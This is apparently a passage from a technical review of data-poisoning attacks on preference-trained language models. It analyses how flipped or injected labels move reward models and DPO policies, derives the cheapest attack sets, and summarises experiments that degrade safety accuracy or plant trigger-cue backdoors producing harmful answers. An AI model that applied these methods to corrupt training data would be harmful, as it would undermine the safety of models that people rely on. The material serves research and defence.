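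This is the best case for the idea that strong preferences give an attacker outsized influence, but the statistical caveat applies fully to it. In the lopsided version, the inferred gap between $i$ and $j$ is 0.70 with a standard error of 1.23, so the votes did not establish that $i$ was better than $j$. The two flips move the gap by 1.12, which is less than the variation expected from which judges happened to vote. In the version with close votes, the standard error is 0.29, so the attacker has to overturn a preference that the votes supported.

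Direct comparisons of $i$ and $j$ shrink the effect here as well. If there are 100 of them and $i$ wins 67, the same two flips against $k$ lower the chance that $i$ beats $j$ from 0.670 to 0.657. This change is about 5% of their earlier effect.

Including direct votes between $i$ and $j$ also changes which labels the attacker should target, because the closer contest now has more influence on the preference between $i$ and $j$. Flipping two of the direct votes, which were split 67–33, moves that preference to 0.651. This shift is small, but it is 50% larger than the shift from flipping two votes in the 99–1 contest.

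### Every flip pushes equally hard

The vote arithmetic seems to conflict with a result that Yang and colleagues prove in their paper on attacks. They study DPO with a log-linear policy, a simplified language model whose answer probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. In that model, flipping a label changes the gradient of the loss, which determines how training adjusts the parameters. The change is the same vector for all parameter values, so it doesn't depend on how strongly the model prefers one answer.

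The reason is short. Let $z$ be the score gap on a pair, winner minus loser. The loss with the original label is $-\log\sigma(z)$, and with the flipped label it is $-\log\sigma(-z)$. The second minus the first is exactly $z$. A flip therefore adds the score gap itself to the loss, which is why the bleach pair's loss rose from 0.01 to 4.6 when the gap was 4.6. In a log-linear policy, with $\theta$ for the weights,

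$$z = \beta\,(\theta\cdot v - b), \qquad v = \psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l),$$

where $\psi$ lists an answer's features, $v$ is the difference between the two answers' features, and $b$ is a constant from the starting model. The gradient of $z$ is $\beta v$, and $\theta$ has dropped out.

Flipping a label removes the original label's upward push on the gap and adds a downward push. On a tied pair, each push has a strength of 0.5. On a pair with a gap of 4.6, the upward push is only 0.01 and the downward push is 0.99. The two strengths add up to 1 in both cases.

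This also helps explain why the two votes whose removal changed the leader in the study by Huang and colleagues were both surprise losses. Removing one of the 99 majority votes from a 99–1 result changes the gap by 0.01, while removing the single dissenting vote makes it infinite. Flipping a label on a near-unanimous pair replaces a label that agrees with a confident model, and barely affects it, with one that contradicts the model and affects it a great deal.

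### Where the leverage comes from

If the push is always the same, the difference in movement must come from what resists it. That is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises when the parameters leave their best values. A standard approximation gives the change in the parameters after one flip as

$$\Delta\theta \approx -H^{-1}\beta v, \qquad H=\sum_j \beta^2\,\sigma(z_j)\big(1-\sigma(z_j)\big)\,v_jv_j^\top,$$

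where the sum runs over all the training pairs. The factor $\sigma(z_j)(1-\sigma(z_j))$ is 0.25 for a tied pair and about 0.01 for one that the model has fitted at 99%. At 99.9% it is 0.001. Once the model is nearly certain about a pair, in other words, that pair does almost nothing to hold the parameters in place.

For a single pair with 100 votes, the formula approximates the arithmetic above. The push is 1 and the curvature is $100\,p(1-p)$, so dividing the push by the curvature gives 0.04 for a tie and 1.01 at 99–1. The exact figure at 99–1 is lower, 0.70, because the curvature increases as the gap narrows.

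With more than one pair, $H$ is a sum over all the pairs, and the flipped pair's own certainty affects only one term. How far the flip moves the model depends on the total curvature in the direction of $v$, and any pair whose answers differ in the same features contributes to that curvature.

Suppose a reward model has a feature for whether an answer warns about a hazard. The training data contains 1,000 pairs of answers, each for a different prompt, that differ only in this feature. Each pair has one label, and 990 of the labels favour the warning. The fitted weight is 4.6, and flipping one label against the warning lowers it by 0.10. Now add 100 pairs in which the answer with the warning is otherwise worse, perhaps rude or rambling, so that judges split evenly. Assume that other data have already fixed the weights for rudeness and rambling. The 100 close pairs add more than twice as much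 curvature to the loss as the 1,000 lopsided ones, so one flip now lowers the weight by only 0.03.

Flipping one of the 990 agreed labels produces exactly the same trained model as flipping one of the close labels in favour of the warning, because both flips add the same linear term to the loss, apart from a constant. In a log-linear model, flipping a label on a near-unanimous pair therefore doesn't move the model more just because that pair is near-unanimous. It moves the model more when all the pairs that bear on the same features are also near-unanimous, or when there are very few such pairs.

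The size of the push is $\beta$ times the length of $v$, so it varies from pair to pair with the features, not directly with the agreement. A flip does little when the two answers have nearly the same features. When Yang and colleagues used a small text encoder to produce features for the Reddit comments in SHP, 35,256 of 160,000 training pairs had no flip impact at all because both comments had the same features. Near-unanimous pairs might push somewhat harder on average, since a large fitted gap requires some difference in features, but plenty of close pairs also have very different answers.

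The same inverse-curvature calculation can rank the labels in a real dataset. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) adapts it to large reward models, estimating how each label affects the loss on a small validation set. The ranking depends on the examples in that set, which is another reason to doubt that one property of a pair determines its leverage for every purpose.

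### One label per pair

The examples with 100 votes are very different from ordinary alignment data. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, whereas Sun and colleagues count over 26,000 comparisons per language model on Chatbot Arena.

If the model fitted a separate score for each answer, a pair judged only once would count as unanimous, and flipping its label would move the fitted gap from plus infinity to minus infinity. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the best answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The single judge has a 27% chance of picking the third answer. If that happens, the fitted model puts the third answer infinitely far ahead, and a policy that maximises the score always chooses it.

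An attacker could produce the same outcome with certainty by flipping that one label. The true preference there is only 73%, far from unanimous, so the label's large effect comes entirely from the shortage of evidence. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) reports a similar effect in practice. When Bradley-Terry scores were fitted to comparisons of agents' behaviour, a single wrong label often reordered the whole ranking dramatically. A least-squares fit to Thurstone's model, an alternative to Bradley-Terry, was more robust.

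Reward models avoid infinite gaps partly because they score answers by features that many prompts share. If a label on the bleach question is flipped, the model must still fit thousands of labels on other prompts that reward the same qualities as the original label. The idea of scoring by features goes back at least to 1973, when Springall made Bradley-Terry scores a weighted sum of known characteristics.

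Even with shared features, a large network may be able to fit every label in its training set, including the noisy ones. If training continued indefinitely, its predictions would become almost certain for close pairs as well as clear ones, and the curvature would approach zero for both. Such a network preserves the difference between a 55% preference and a 99% preference only if something limits training before that point.

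### Penalties and short training

Penalizing large parameters is one way to keep the effect of a flip finite. If we add half the squared gap to the total loss in the 100-vote example, one flip moves the gap by 0.04 at 50–50, 0.08 at 90–10, 0.19 at 99–1 and 0.22 at 100–0. Flipping a vote on the unanimous pair still has more than five times the effect of flipping one on the tied pair. This kind of penalty adds a constant $\lambda$ (here 1) to the curvature in every direction, which matters most where the data supply almost no curvature.

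Other penalties act on the probabilities. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses one whose resistance is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ when the fitted probability is $1-\varepsilon$, which guarantees that the optimal gap is finite even for a unanimous pair.

Penalties also pull the model away from what the honest labels support. Yang and colleagues measured both the benefit and the harm in their paper on defences. They trained log-linear policies on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, after a targeted attack had flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels. They calculated how far each policy was from one trained on clean labels with no penalty, using the KL divergence over held-out pairs of answers, where lower is better.

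| Dataset | 5% flipped, no penalty | 5% flipped, penalty | 30% flipped, no penalty | 30% flipped, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.043 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.072 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, the penalty removed between 40% and 61% of the divergence. With 5% flipped, it did more harm than the attack. The second result is the more relevant one for a small poisoning budget, and even 5% is far more than the one or two flips in the worked examples. (The paper's main proposal, which discards or downweights the pairs with the largest potential push, is a separate defence.)

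Stopping training early also limits the damage, and developers often do so for other reasons. Zhu and colleagues note that reward models tend to get worse on held-out comparisons after one pass through the data. They also show the extreme case, a single gradient step from equal scores. Because the model starts by giving every answer a 50% chance of winning, each vote changes the scores by the same amount, and the gap between two answers' scores after the step depends only on each answer's wins minus its losses. Flipping a vote in a 99–1 comparison therefore moves the gap exactly as far as flipping one in a 50–50 comparison.

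The advantage of near-unanimous pairs grows during training. Yang and colleagues show that in a direction with no curvature, the displacement caused by an attack grows in proportion to the number of training steps. Suppose training follows the average loss over 100 votes and stops when the gap on a 99–1 pair has just passed 2, which takes about ten units of training time (steps multiplied by step size). By then, flipping one vote can have moved the gap by at most 0.1. If training ran until the gap settled at its final value, the same flip would move it by 0.7.

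It is unclear how much of this carries over to a full language model. Yang and colleagues' identity still holds at any given moment for a neural policy trained with DPO, but the vector is then the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which changes as the network learns. The loss can also have many low points, so the push and the local curvature aren't enough to predict where training ends up.

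### When a changed gap changes behaviour

A developer cares about scores because of what the language model goes on to write. For two answers, the best policy under RLHF's KL penalty satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(A|x)}{\pi(B|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B|x)} + \frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}.$$

The effect of a changed gap therefore depends on $\beta$ and the starting model. The table shows the chance that the trained policy writes the first answer, given that it writes one of the two. It assumes the starting model is equally likely to write either.

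| Change to the data | Score gap | Policy at $\beta=1$ | Policy at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flip, 99–1 vote | 4.60 → 3.89 | 99% → 98% | over 99.99% both times |
| One flip, 50–50 vote | 0 → −0.04 | 50% → 49% | 50% → 40% |
| Two flips, $i$ against $j$ inferred through $k$ | 0.70 → −0.42 | 67% → 40% | 99.9% → 1.5% |
| The same two flips, with 100 direct votes | 0.71 → 0.65 | 67% → 66% | 99.9% both times |

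At $\beta=1$, the policy reproduces the judges' shares, so one flip changes its output by one percentage point on either directly compared pair. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, a flip on the tied pair changes the output by ten percentage points. A flip on the near-unanimous pair moves the score gap eighteen times as far as that flip does, but it has no visible effect on the output because the policy has virtually no chance of writing the bleach recommendation either way.

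As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the policy always writes the highest-scoring answer, so a change in the scores matters only if it changes which answer scores highest. Similarly, Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly to be useful for improving a language model's outputs. Softening a 99–1 preference does not change the order of the two answers.

The third row is the exception. Softening one strong preference there reverses a different one, and the small $\beta$ magnifies the result, so the policy switches almost completely from the full warning to the curt one. It still avoids the dangerous recommendation. Nobody compared the two warnings directly in this row, and the effect disappears when direct votes are included.

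A second exception comes from the starting model. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so one answer can easily be $e^{42}$ times as likely as another before alignment begins. Suppose the starting model favours the bleach recommendation over the warning by that much. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 4.6 adds 46 to the log-odds of the warning, just enough to overcome the 42, and the policy writes the warning 98% of the time. After one flip, the gap is 3.9 and adds only 39, so the policy writes the warning 4% of the time, although 98 of the 100 recorded votes still favour it.

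## How few labels must an attacker change to reach a chosen result?

An attacker usually has a particular result in mind, such as a model that writes longer answers, and wants to reach it by changing as few labels as possible. Kusaka and colleagues worked out how to do this for a reward model with fixed features. In their analysis, changing a label counts the same however strongly the judges agreed on it, but agreement still affects how much change the attacker's target requires.

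### The cheapest attack is a linear program

For each of the $N$ pairs in the dataset, let $q_i$ be the share of honest labels that favour the first answer. In this model, the attacker can move these shares freely between 0 and 1, and the size of the attack is the total distance they move. Lowering one share from 1 to 0 counts the same as lowering ten shares by 0.1 each.

The reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of $n$ features. Let $v_i$ be the first answer's features minus the second's, and $\theta$ the weights. Training has found the best weights when

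$$\sum_i v_i\,\big(q_i-\sigma(\theta\cdot v_i)\big)=0.$$

The labels enter this condition only through the sum of $q_i v_i$. Two sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model, even if they disagree on thousands of pairs. So an attacker who already has one set of shares $q'$ that gives the desired model can look for a cheaper set with the same sum:

$$\min_\zeta \sum_i|\zeta_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \zeta_i v_i=\sum_i (q'_i-q_i)\,v_i, \qquad -q_i\le\zeta_i\le 1-q_i.$$

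Here $\zeta_i$ is the change to the share on pair $i$. The equation keeps the resulting reward model the same, and the inequalities keep every share between 0 and 1. Splitting each change into an upward and a downward part makes the whole problem linear, so standard software can solve it.

Suppose the only feature is the number of safety warnings in an answer. The first answer has one more warning than the second in 500 pairs, and two more in another 500. In every pair, 99% of the labels favour the first answer. An attacker plans to lower that share from 0.99 to 0.09 in 100 of the one-warning pairs, a total change of 90. Lowering it by the same amount in 50 of the two-warning pairs is a total change of only 45, but it produces the same reward model, because the sum of the changes is the same once each is multiplied by the difference in warnings.

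### What agreement changes

The judges' level of agreement limits $\zeta_i$. A share of 0.99 can fall by 0.99 or rise by 0.01, while a share of 0.5 can move by 0.5 in either direction. A shift of a given size adds the same amount to the attacker's total change on either pair.

If the judges had been evenly split on the two-warning pairs, the attacker could still have made the same change to the sum by moving the shares a total of 45, but would have had to alter at least 90 pairs instead of 46. Near-unanimous pairs let an attacker concentrate the changes, which could help someone who can reach only part of the dataset. With one label per pair, this advantage disappears because every flip moves a share by 1.

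Certainty has a larger effect on the right-hand side of the equation, which measures how much movement the target requires. Because near-certain data has low curvature, lowering a score gap from 4.6 to 3.9 changes the probability by 0.01, whereas lowering one from 0 to −0.7 changes it by 0.17. An attacker who only wants to weaken strong preferences therefore needs to change few labels.

### Bounds on the cost, and why more features help the defender

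Kusaka and colleagues also bound the minimum cost without solving the program. Let $d=q'-q$ be the attacker's original plan, and let $Pd$ be the changes with the smallest sum of squares that would have the same effect on the reward model, ignoring the limits of 0 and 1. Then

$$\frac{\|Pd\|_2^2}{\|Pd\|_\infty}\;\le\;\text{minimum cost}\;\le\;\min\left\{\left\|\frac{a\,d+b\,Pd}{a+b}\right\|_1,\ \|d\|_1\right\}.$$

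The number $a$ is how far the changes $Pd$ would push any share past 0 or 1, and $b$ is the distance from the most extreme share in the attacker's plan to the nearer of those limits. In the safety warnings example, the lower bound is 45, which the attacker can achieve, and the upper bound is 54.

The upper bound is much less useful when each pair has a single label. The plan then contains only zeros and ones, so $b$ is zero, and the formula usually returns the number of label changes in the original plan.

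An attacker can eliminate more unnecessary label changes when the reward model has few features relative to the data. The equation imposes at most $n$ conditions on $N$ changes, so the attacker has at least $N-n$ independent ways to alter the shares without affecting the reward model, and can use them to cancel changes the attack doesn't need. On HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs, a model with 3,072 features leaves at least 157,728 such ways. Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding features to a fixed set never reduces the minimum number of label changes needed to reach a given target.

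That protection can fail if training also changes the features. In the worst case, the $n$ conditions collapse into one:

$$\sum_i g_i\,\zeta_i=\sum_i g_i\,(q'_i-q_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the score gap on pair $i$ under the attacker's target model. A unit of movement now counts in proportion to $g_i$, so the cheapest attack starts with the pairs that have the widest target gaps, provided their shares have room to move in the right direction. Strong preferences are better value here, but they are the target model's preferences, which may be the opposite of the judges'. Kusaka and colleagues regard this case as too pessimistic for defenders, because the features it needs may not exist and training may settle on a different model.

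### How much the program saves in practice

In tests with random features, Kusaka and colleagues found that an attack could use fewer label changes once there were about five times as many pairs as features. Rounding the changes to whole labels did little harm when the dataset was large enough. Even with one label per pair, rounding could produce an error in the fitted preferences as small as a tenth of the original attack's effect.

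Kusaka and colleagues then applied the program to an existing attack, RLHFPoison, which flips labels so that the trained model writes longer answers. The original attack flipped 5% of the labels in HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of 73,907 safety comparisons. They trained three open language models with DPO on each version of the data. The last two columns show how much longer these models' answers were than those of a model trained on clean labels.

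| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
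| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings rise with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. The program saved nothing on a third dataset, which had about 3,056 training pairs, fewer than the number of features in any of the models.

The evidence that attacks with fewer flips work equally well is weaker. On HH-RLHF, making 30% fewer flips halved the effect on Phi-3.5-mini. Rounding may partly explain this, because the best solution can leave as many as one share per feature partway between 0 and 1, or up to 3,072 here, and the whole attack makes only about 5,600 flips. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the larger Llama model's answers became longer after the number of flips was reduced, although in theory the effect should stay the same. The comparison also lacks a control in which the attacker drops the same number of flips at random, so it's hard to tell how much of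 the remaining effect is due to the program's choice of labels.

The program finds the fewest label flips needed to produce a given reward model, but even where it reduces the number most, an attacker must still flip thousands of labels.

### When the attacker can only flip whole labels

Yang and colleagues, in their paper on attacks, study an attacker who cannot move a share by 0.3 and must either flip a label or leave it alone. They assume DPO with a log-linear policy, where each flip adds the same vector to the gradient whatever the current weights are. The attacker computes $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the clean loss at the target weights, and looks for the smallest set of flips that cancels it:

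$$\min_{x}\sum_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i\,\beta v_i=-g^\dagger,\qquad x_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the winner's features minus the loser's, and $x_i$ is 1 if the attacker flips pair $i$. Apart from the scaling by $\beta$ and a penalty on the weights, this is the linear program with each $x_i$ restricted to 0 or 1.

Forbidding fractions makes the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even with a single feature, the attacker must find numbers in a list that add up to an exact total, which is the subset-sum problem. This gives a defender little protection, because particular cases can be easy and an attacker may accept a result close to the target.

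Yang and colleagues also derive a simple lower bound. They scale the features so that no answer's feature vector is longer than 1. The difference between two answers is then at most 2, and a flip can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$. An attack that hits the target exactly therefore needs at least

$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|_2}{2\beta}$$

flips.

In the earlier example, 1,000 pairs differ only in whether the answer warns about a hazard, and the warning wins 990 of them. The attacker wants a model that gives the warning a 90% chance of winning. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no penalty, the clean gradient at the target has length $0.1\times(990-900)=9$, so the bound is $9/0.2=45$ flips. The attacker actually needs 90, because each flip shifts the gradient by 0.1 rather than the maximum of 0.2.

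Those 90 flips lower the score gap by 2.4. If the labels had started at 500 each, the same drop would have taken 417 flips. Reversing the preference, however, would have taken far fewer flips from that even split than from the uneven one.

### A test with a reachable target

Yang and colleagues propose two search methods. The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack searches for the fewest label flips, and the Binary Matching Pursuit Attack searches for a good set of flips within a fixed budget. They tested both on 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, using 768 features from a small text encoder.

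The target was the sum of the vectors that flipping seven randomly chosen pairs would produce, so a solution was guaranteed to exist. Both methods found exactly those seven pairs. After retraining, the policy's distance from one trained on the clean labels was 0.224, measured by the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. In related runs, the distance from the target policy was about 0.012.

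This shows that the methods can find a hidden set of flips, but not that a real attacker could usually reach a chosen target. Fifty labels allow only $2^{50}$ combinations, which give isolated points in a 768-dimensional space. A target chosen for the outputs it would produce, rather than built from those labels, would almost certainly not match any of these points. Seven flips are also 14% of the dataset.

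The small distance from the target is also weak evidence. When the researchers changed a search setting so that the lattice method missed most of the right labels, the retrained policy ended up about as close to the target as before. They attribute this to the limited number of pairs.

In their later paper on defences, Yang and colleagues aimed the second method at a harder target, a policy opposed to the clean one, without ensuring that any set of flips could reach it. They also tried weaker versions in case the budget was too small. The budget was 48,000 flips among 160,000 pairs, which they call a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

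### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how many new pairs an attacker must add to bring the trained policy within a set distance of a target policy. They assume the attacker knows the whole training setup and can write two answers with any desired difference in features. They leave label flipping to future work.

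For RLHF with a KL penalty and single-turn answers, they prove that the attacker needs no more than

$$\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2+2\bar n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.28}\right\rceil$$

added pairs. Here $\omega^\dagger$ is the target reward model's weights, $\bar n$ the number of clean pairs, and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty on large weights. With no clean data, $\lambda=1$ and weights of length 1, the limit is four pairs. With 1,000 clean pairs it is about 7,200.

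The 0.28 comes from the Bradley-Terry curve. Suppose an added pair is labeled to match the target model's preference, and the target model scores the preferred answer $x$ higher than the other. A larger $x$ gives the pair more effect on the weights, but that effect is also multiplied by $1/(1+e^x)$, which shrinks as the model's preference gets stronger. The product, $x/(1+e^x)$, peaks at 0.28 when $x$ is about 1.28, a preference of 78%. At 99% it is only 0.05. By this measure, an attacker who can choose how different the two answers are does best with pairs where the target model has only a moderate preference.

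The upper limit for DPO also grows with the clean dataset. Nika and colleagues prove a lower limit as well:

$$2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{0.56}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil-\bar n,$$

where the norm is the distance between the target's weights and the starting model's, and $\epsilon'$ is the allowed error. With $\lambda=1$, a distance of 10 and negligible error, the attacker needs at least $360-\bar n$ pairs. That means at least 260 if there are 100 clean pairs, but with 1,000 the result is negative and rules nothing out.

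Growth with dataset size is proved only for the number of pairs that would be enough, not for the number the attacker needs. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues summarise the result more strongly, saying that the attacker needs a number of pairs that grows linearly with the dataset.

Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model. This conclusion rests on comparing DPO's lower limit with RLHF's upper limit, so it is also uninformative when there is a lot of clean data. For a dataset the size of HH-RLHF with $\lambda=1$, the target's weights would have to be more than 200 away from the starting model's for the comparison to be informative, and that distance is enough to change the log-odds between two answers by over 400.

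### Why the numbers differ so much

Seven flips, thousands of flips and a limit that grows with the dataset can all be correct, because they are answers to different questions. With the 1,000 hazard pairs, an attacker can lower the warning's share of wins from 99% to 90% by flipping 90 labels or by injecting 100 pairs in which the warning loses, since $990/1100=0.9$. Lowering it to 49% takes 500 flips or about 1,020 injected pairs. Flipping takes fewer changes because each flip removes an honest label as well as adding a false one. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, all four numbers grow tenfold.

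Both attacks therefore need more corrupted pairs as the amount of honest data relevant to the target grows. But an attacker who injects pairs can avoid this by using a feature that no clean pair contains. To give such a feature a weight of 3, with $\lambda=1$ in a loss summed over all pairs, about 33 suitable pairs are enough whether the clean dataset has a thousand pairs or a million. Flipping existing labels could not teach the model that feature.

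The theory behind all these numbers assumes that the attacker knows the features, that the features stay fixed, and that training finds the best possible weights. When a neural network is trained with DPO, the features change. Yang and colleagues point out that, in that case, flipping labels to cancel the gradient at the target makes the target a point where training could stop, but training may never reach it. In RLHF, a poisoned reward model affects what the language model writes only through a second stage of training.

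The analysis of injection also assumes that real text exists for any feature difference the attacker wants, which favours the attacker. But the assumption that features are fixed may favour the defender, because a large network might learn a new feature for a narrow set of prompts that the clean data barely covers. The number of poisoned pairs needed could then stay small as the dataset grows.

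## Do experiments show that flipping clear-cut pairs works better than flipping others?

Several research groups have gone beyond the fixed-feature theory by training real networks on data with some labels flipped, using different rules to choose which ones. Deliberately chosen flips usually did more damage than random ones, but it is less clear that this was because judges would have agreed on the chosen pairs.

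### Safety features, reward gaps and random flips

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, starting from the 1-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2.

The researchers chose which labels to flip by training a sparse autoencoder on a clean reward model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as insults or refusals of illegal requests. The researchers found the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate how closely each one related to safety, and kept 32 with the top rating. They then scored each pair by how much more the preferred answer activated the safe features,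 and how much less it activated the unsafe ones, than the rejected answer did. In one high-scoring pair, the preferred answer refused to reveal a stranger's credit card details and the rejected answer agreed to.

The researchers flipped the highest-scoring pairs, at rates from 0.5% (about 510 pairs) to 5% (about 5,100). As controls, they flipped either the same number of pairs at random or the pairs with the widest score gaps under the clean reward model. They tested the retrained models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known right answers, where random guessing would get about 50% right.

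| Pairs flipped | 1B safety, 0.5% flipped | 1B safety, 5% | 1B chat, 5% | 3B safety, 0.5% | 3B safety, 5% | 3B chat, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Widest reward gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 | 93.2 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Highest safety score | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Flipping random pairs barely affected safety accuracy, even when 5% of pairs were flipped. Flipping the pairs with the widest reward gaps lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy by 15 points and its chat accuracy by 32. This is good evidence that flips do more damage on pairs where a fitted model is confident than on randomly chosen pairs.

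Flipping pairs selected by safety score lowered safety accuracy more than flipping the pairs with the widest gaps, and it left chat accuracy intact. If the model's confidence mainly determined how much effect a flip has, flipping the widest-gap pairs should have lowered safety accuracy at least as much.

The size of this advantage is uncertain for small attacks. Shi and colleagues tried twelve variations on their method with the smaller model. When 0.5% of pairs were flipped, their standard settings lowered safety accuracy the most. Using 16 features instead of 32 left safety accuracy at 90.7%, so it did slightly less damage than reward-gap flips, which left it at 89.9%. When 5% of pairs were flipped, eleven of the twelve variations did more damage to safety than reward-gap flips.

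They also ranked pairs using scores from GPT-4o-mini, a separate language model. Flipping the top 5% on that ranking left the smaller model's safety accuracy at 91.9%, while chat accuracy fell to 76.8%. This is some evidence against the idea that pairs which look clear-cut to an outside judge are especially useful to an attacker, although one model's scores may be too coarse to rank so many pairs well.

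All these measurements are of reward models. Shi and colleagues did not go on to train a language model with the poisoned rewards.

### Why a wide gap can help

Flipping pairs with wide score gaps might damage a model so broadly because those flips push harder against what the model has learned. With fixed features, a flip pushes the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction $-v$, whatever their current values, where $v$ is the difference between the two answers' features. Yang and colleagues showed this for log-linear DPO. The part of the push directly opposing $\theta$ has length $z/\|\theta\|$, where $z=\theta\cdot v$ is the score gap, so it grows with the gap.

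An attacker who wants to undo training in general should therefore flip pairs with wide gaps. One who wants to damage only safety would do better to flip pairs whose answers differ mainly in safety. A wide gap doesn't particularly help an attacker who wants to teach the model something unrelated. This reasoning ignores differences in curvature, but it fits the pattern that Shi and colleagues found.

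### Choosing by score in DPO

The reward-gap rule that Shi and colleagues used as a control comes from an earlier paper on DPO, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024). Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a policy on 42,537 clean harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF. They ranked the pairs by the score gap this policy implied, altered those with the largest gaps, and trained a new policy on the altered dataset. They repeated this with 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma.

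The main result is that altering 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, can be enough for the attack to work. But besides flipping labels, the attacker adds a cue to the end of each altered prompt, aiming to make the trained model give harmful answers whenever the cue appears. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2's answers were.

| Share of pairs altered | Random, 2 passes through the data | Widest gap, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Widest gap, 5 passes |
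|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five training passes, flipping the 0.5% of pairs with the largest gap between the two responses did as much harm as flipping 4% at random. After two passes, the 0.5% attack did almost no harm. It was also weaker on Mistral, where the harm score after five passes, measured with a clean reward model, was 1.62 at 0.5% and 4.57 at 1%.

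Without the cue, choosing pairs by gap helped much less. Flipping 25% of the labels by gap had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Flipping a random half leaves the labels with no information about which answer is better, so the chosen flips seem to have roughly cancelled the safety training. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider an attack of this size impractical, since it means changing more than 10,000 labels.

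A twofold saving is about what we would expect from the fixed-feature argument. If a flip's effect is proportional to the pair's gap, flipping a quarter of the pairs can match flipping a random half, as long as that quarter contains half of the total gap. If the gaps followed an exponential distribution, the quarter with the largest gaps would contain about 60% of the total.

Choosing pairs by the direction of their gradients beat random selection but did worse than choosing by gap. Combining the two rules did not help at small budgets. At 1% on Mistral, it lowered the harm score after five passes from 4.57 to 2.82. Spreading the chosen pairs across topics made no clear difference.

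The pairs with the widest gaps varied from model to model. Mistral's and Gemma's lists of the top 0.5% overlapped by 22%, and Llama 2's had almost nothing in common with either. Whether people agree about a pair doesn't depend on the model being trained, so the three lists should have been much more alike if the gaps mainly measured human agreement.

### When choosing by gap made no difference

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, had already tested a similar rule on reward models, using the same harmlessness data but also adding a cue to the altered prompts. Altering the pairs with the widest score gaps under a clean reward model worked about as well as altering pairs chosen at random. Restricting the attack to prompts on a single harmful topic also made little difference.

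Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages make it more robust than DPO to this kind of selection. That can't explain Rando and Tramèr's result, because the choice of pairs made no difference even to the reward model, which is trained in the first stage.

The cue may be a better explanation. No clean pair contains it, so the reward model learns its meaning only from the altered pairs, whichever ones the attacker picks. When Shi and colleagues flipped labels without adding a cue, choosing pairs by gap clearly worked better than choosing them at random in reward models too.

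But if the cue makes selection irrelevant, it's hard to see why selection helped so much in DPO. Answer length may explain it. DPO's score gap adds up changes in probability over every word of an answer, so long answers can have wide gaps even when judges wouldn't find the choice especially clear. Pathmanathan and colleagues' comparisons don't separate the effect of length from the effect of the gap.

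### An attack that avoids clear-cut pairs

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) got good results in *RLHFPoison* by flipping pairs on which the clean reward model was unsure. They wanted to make a language model write longer answers without becoming less safe. Kusaka and colleagues later carried out the same attack with up to 30% fewer flips, though sometimes with less effect.

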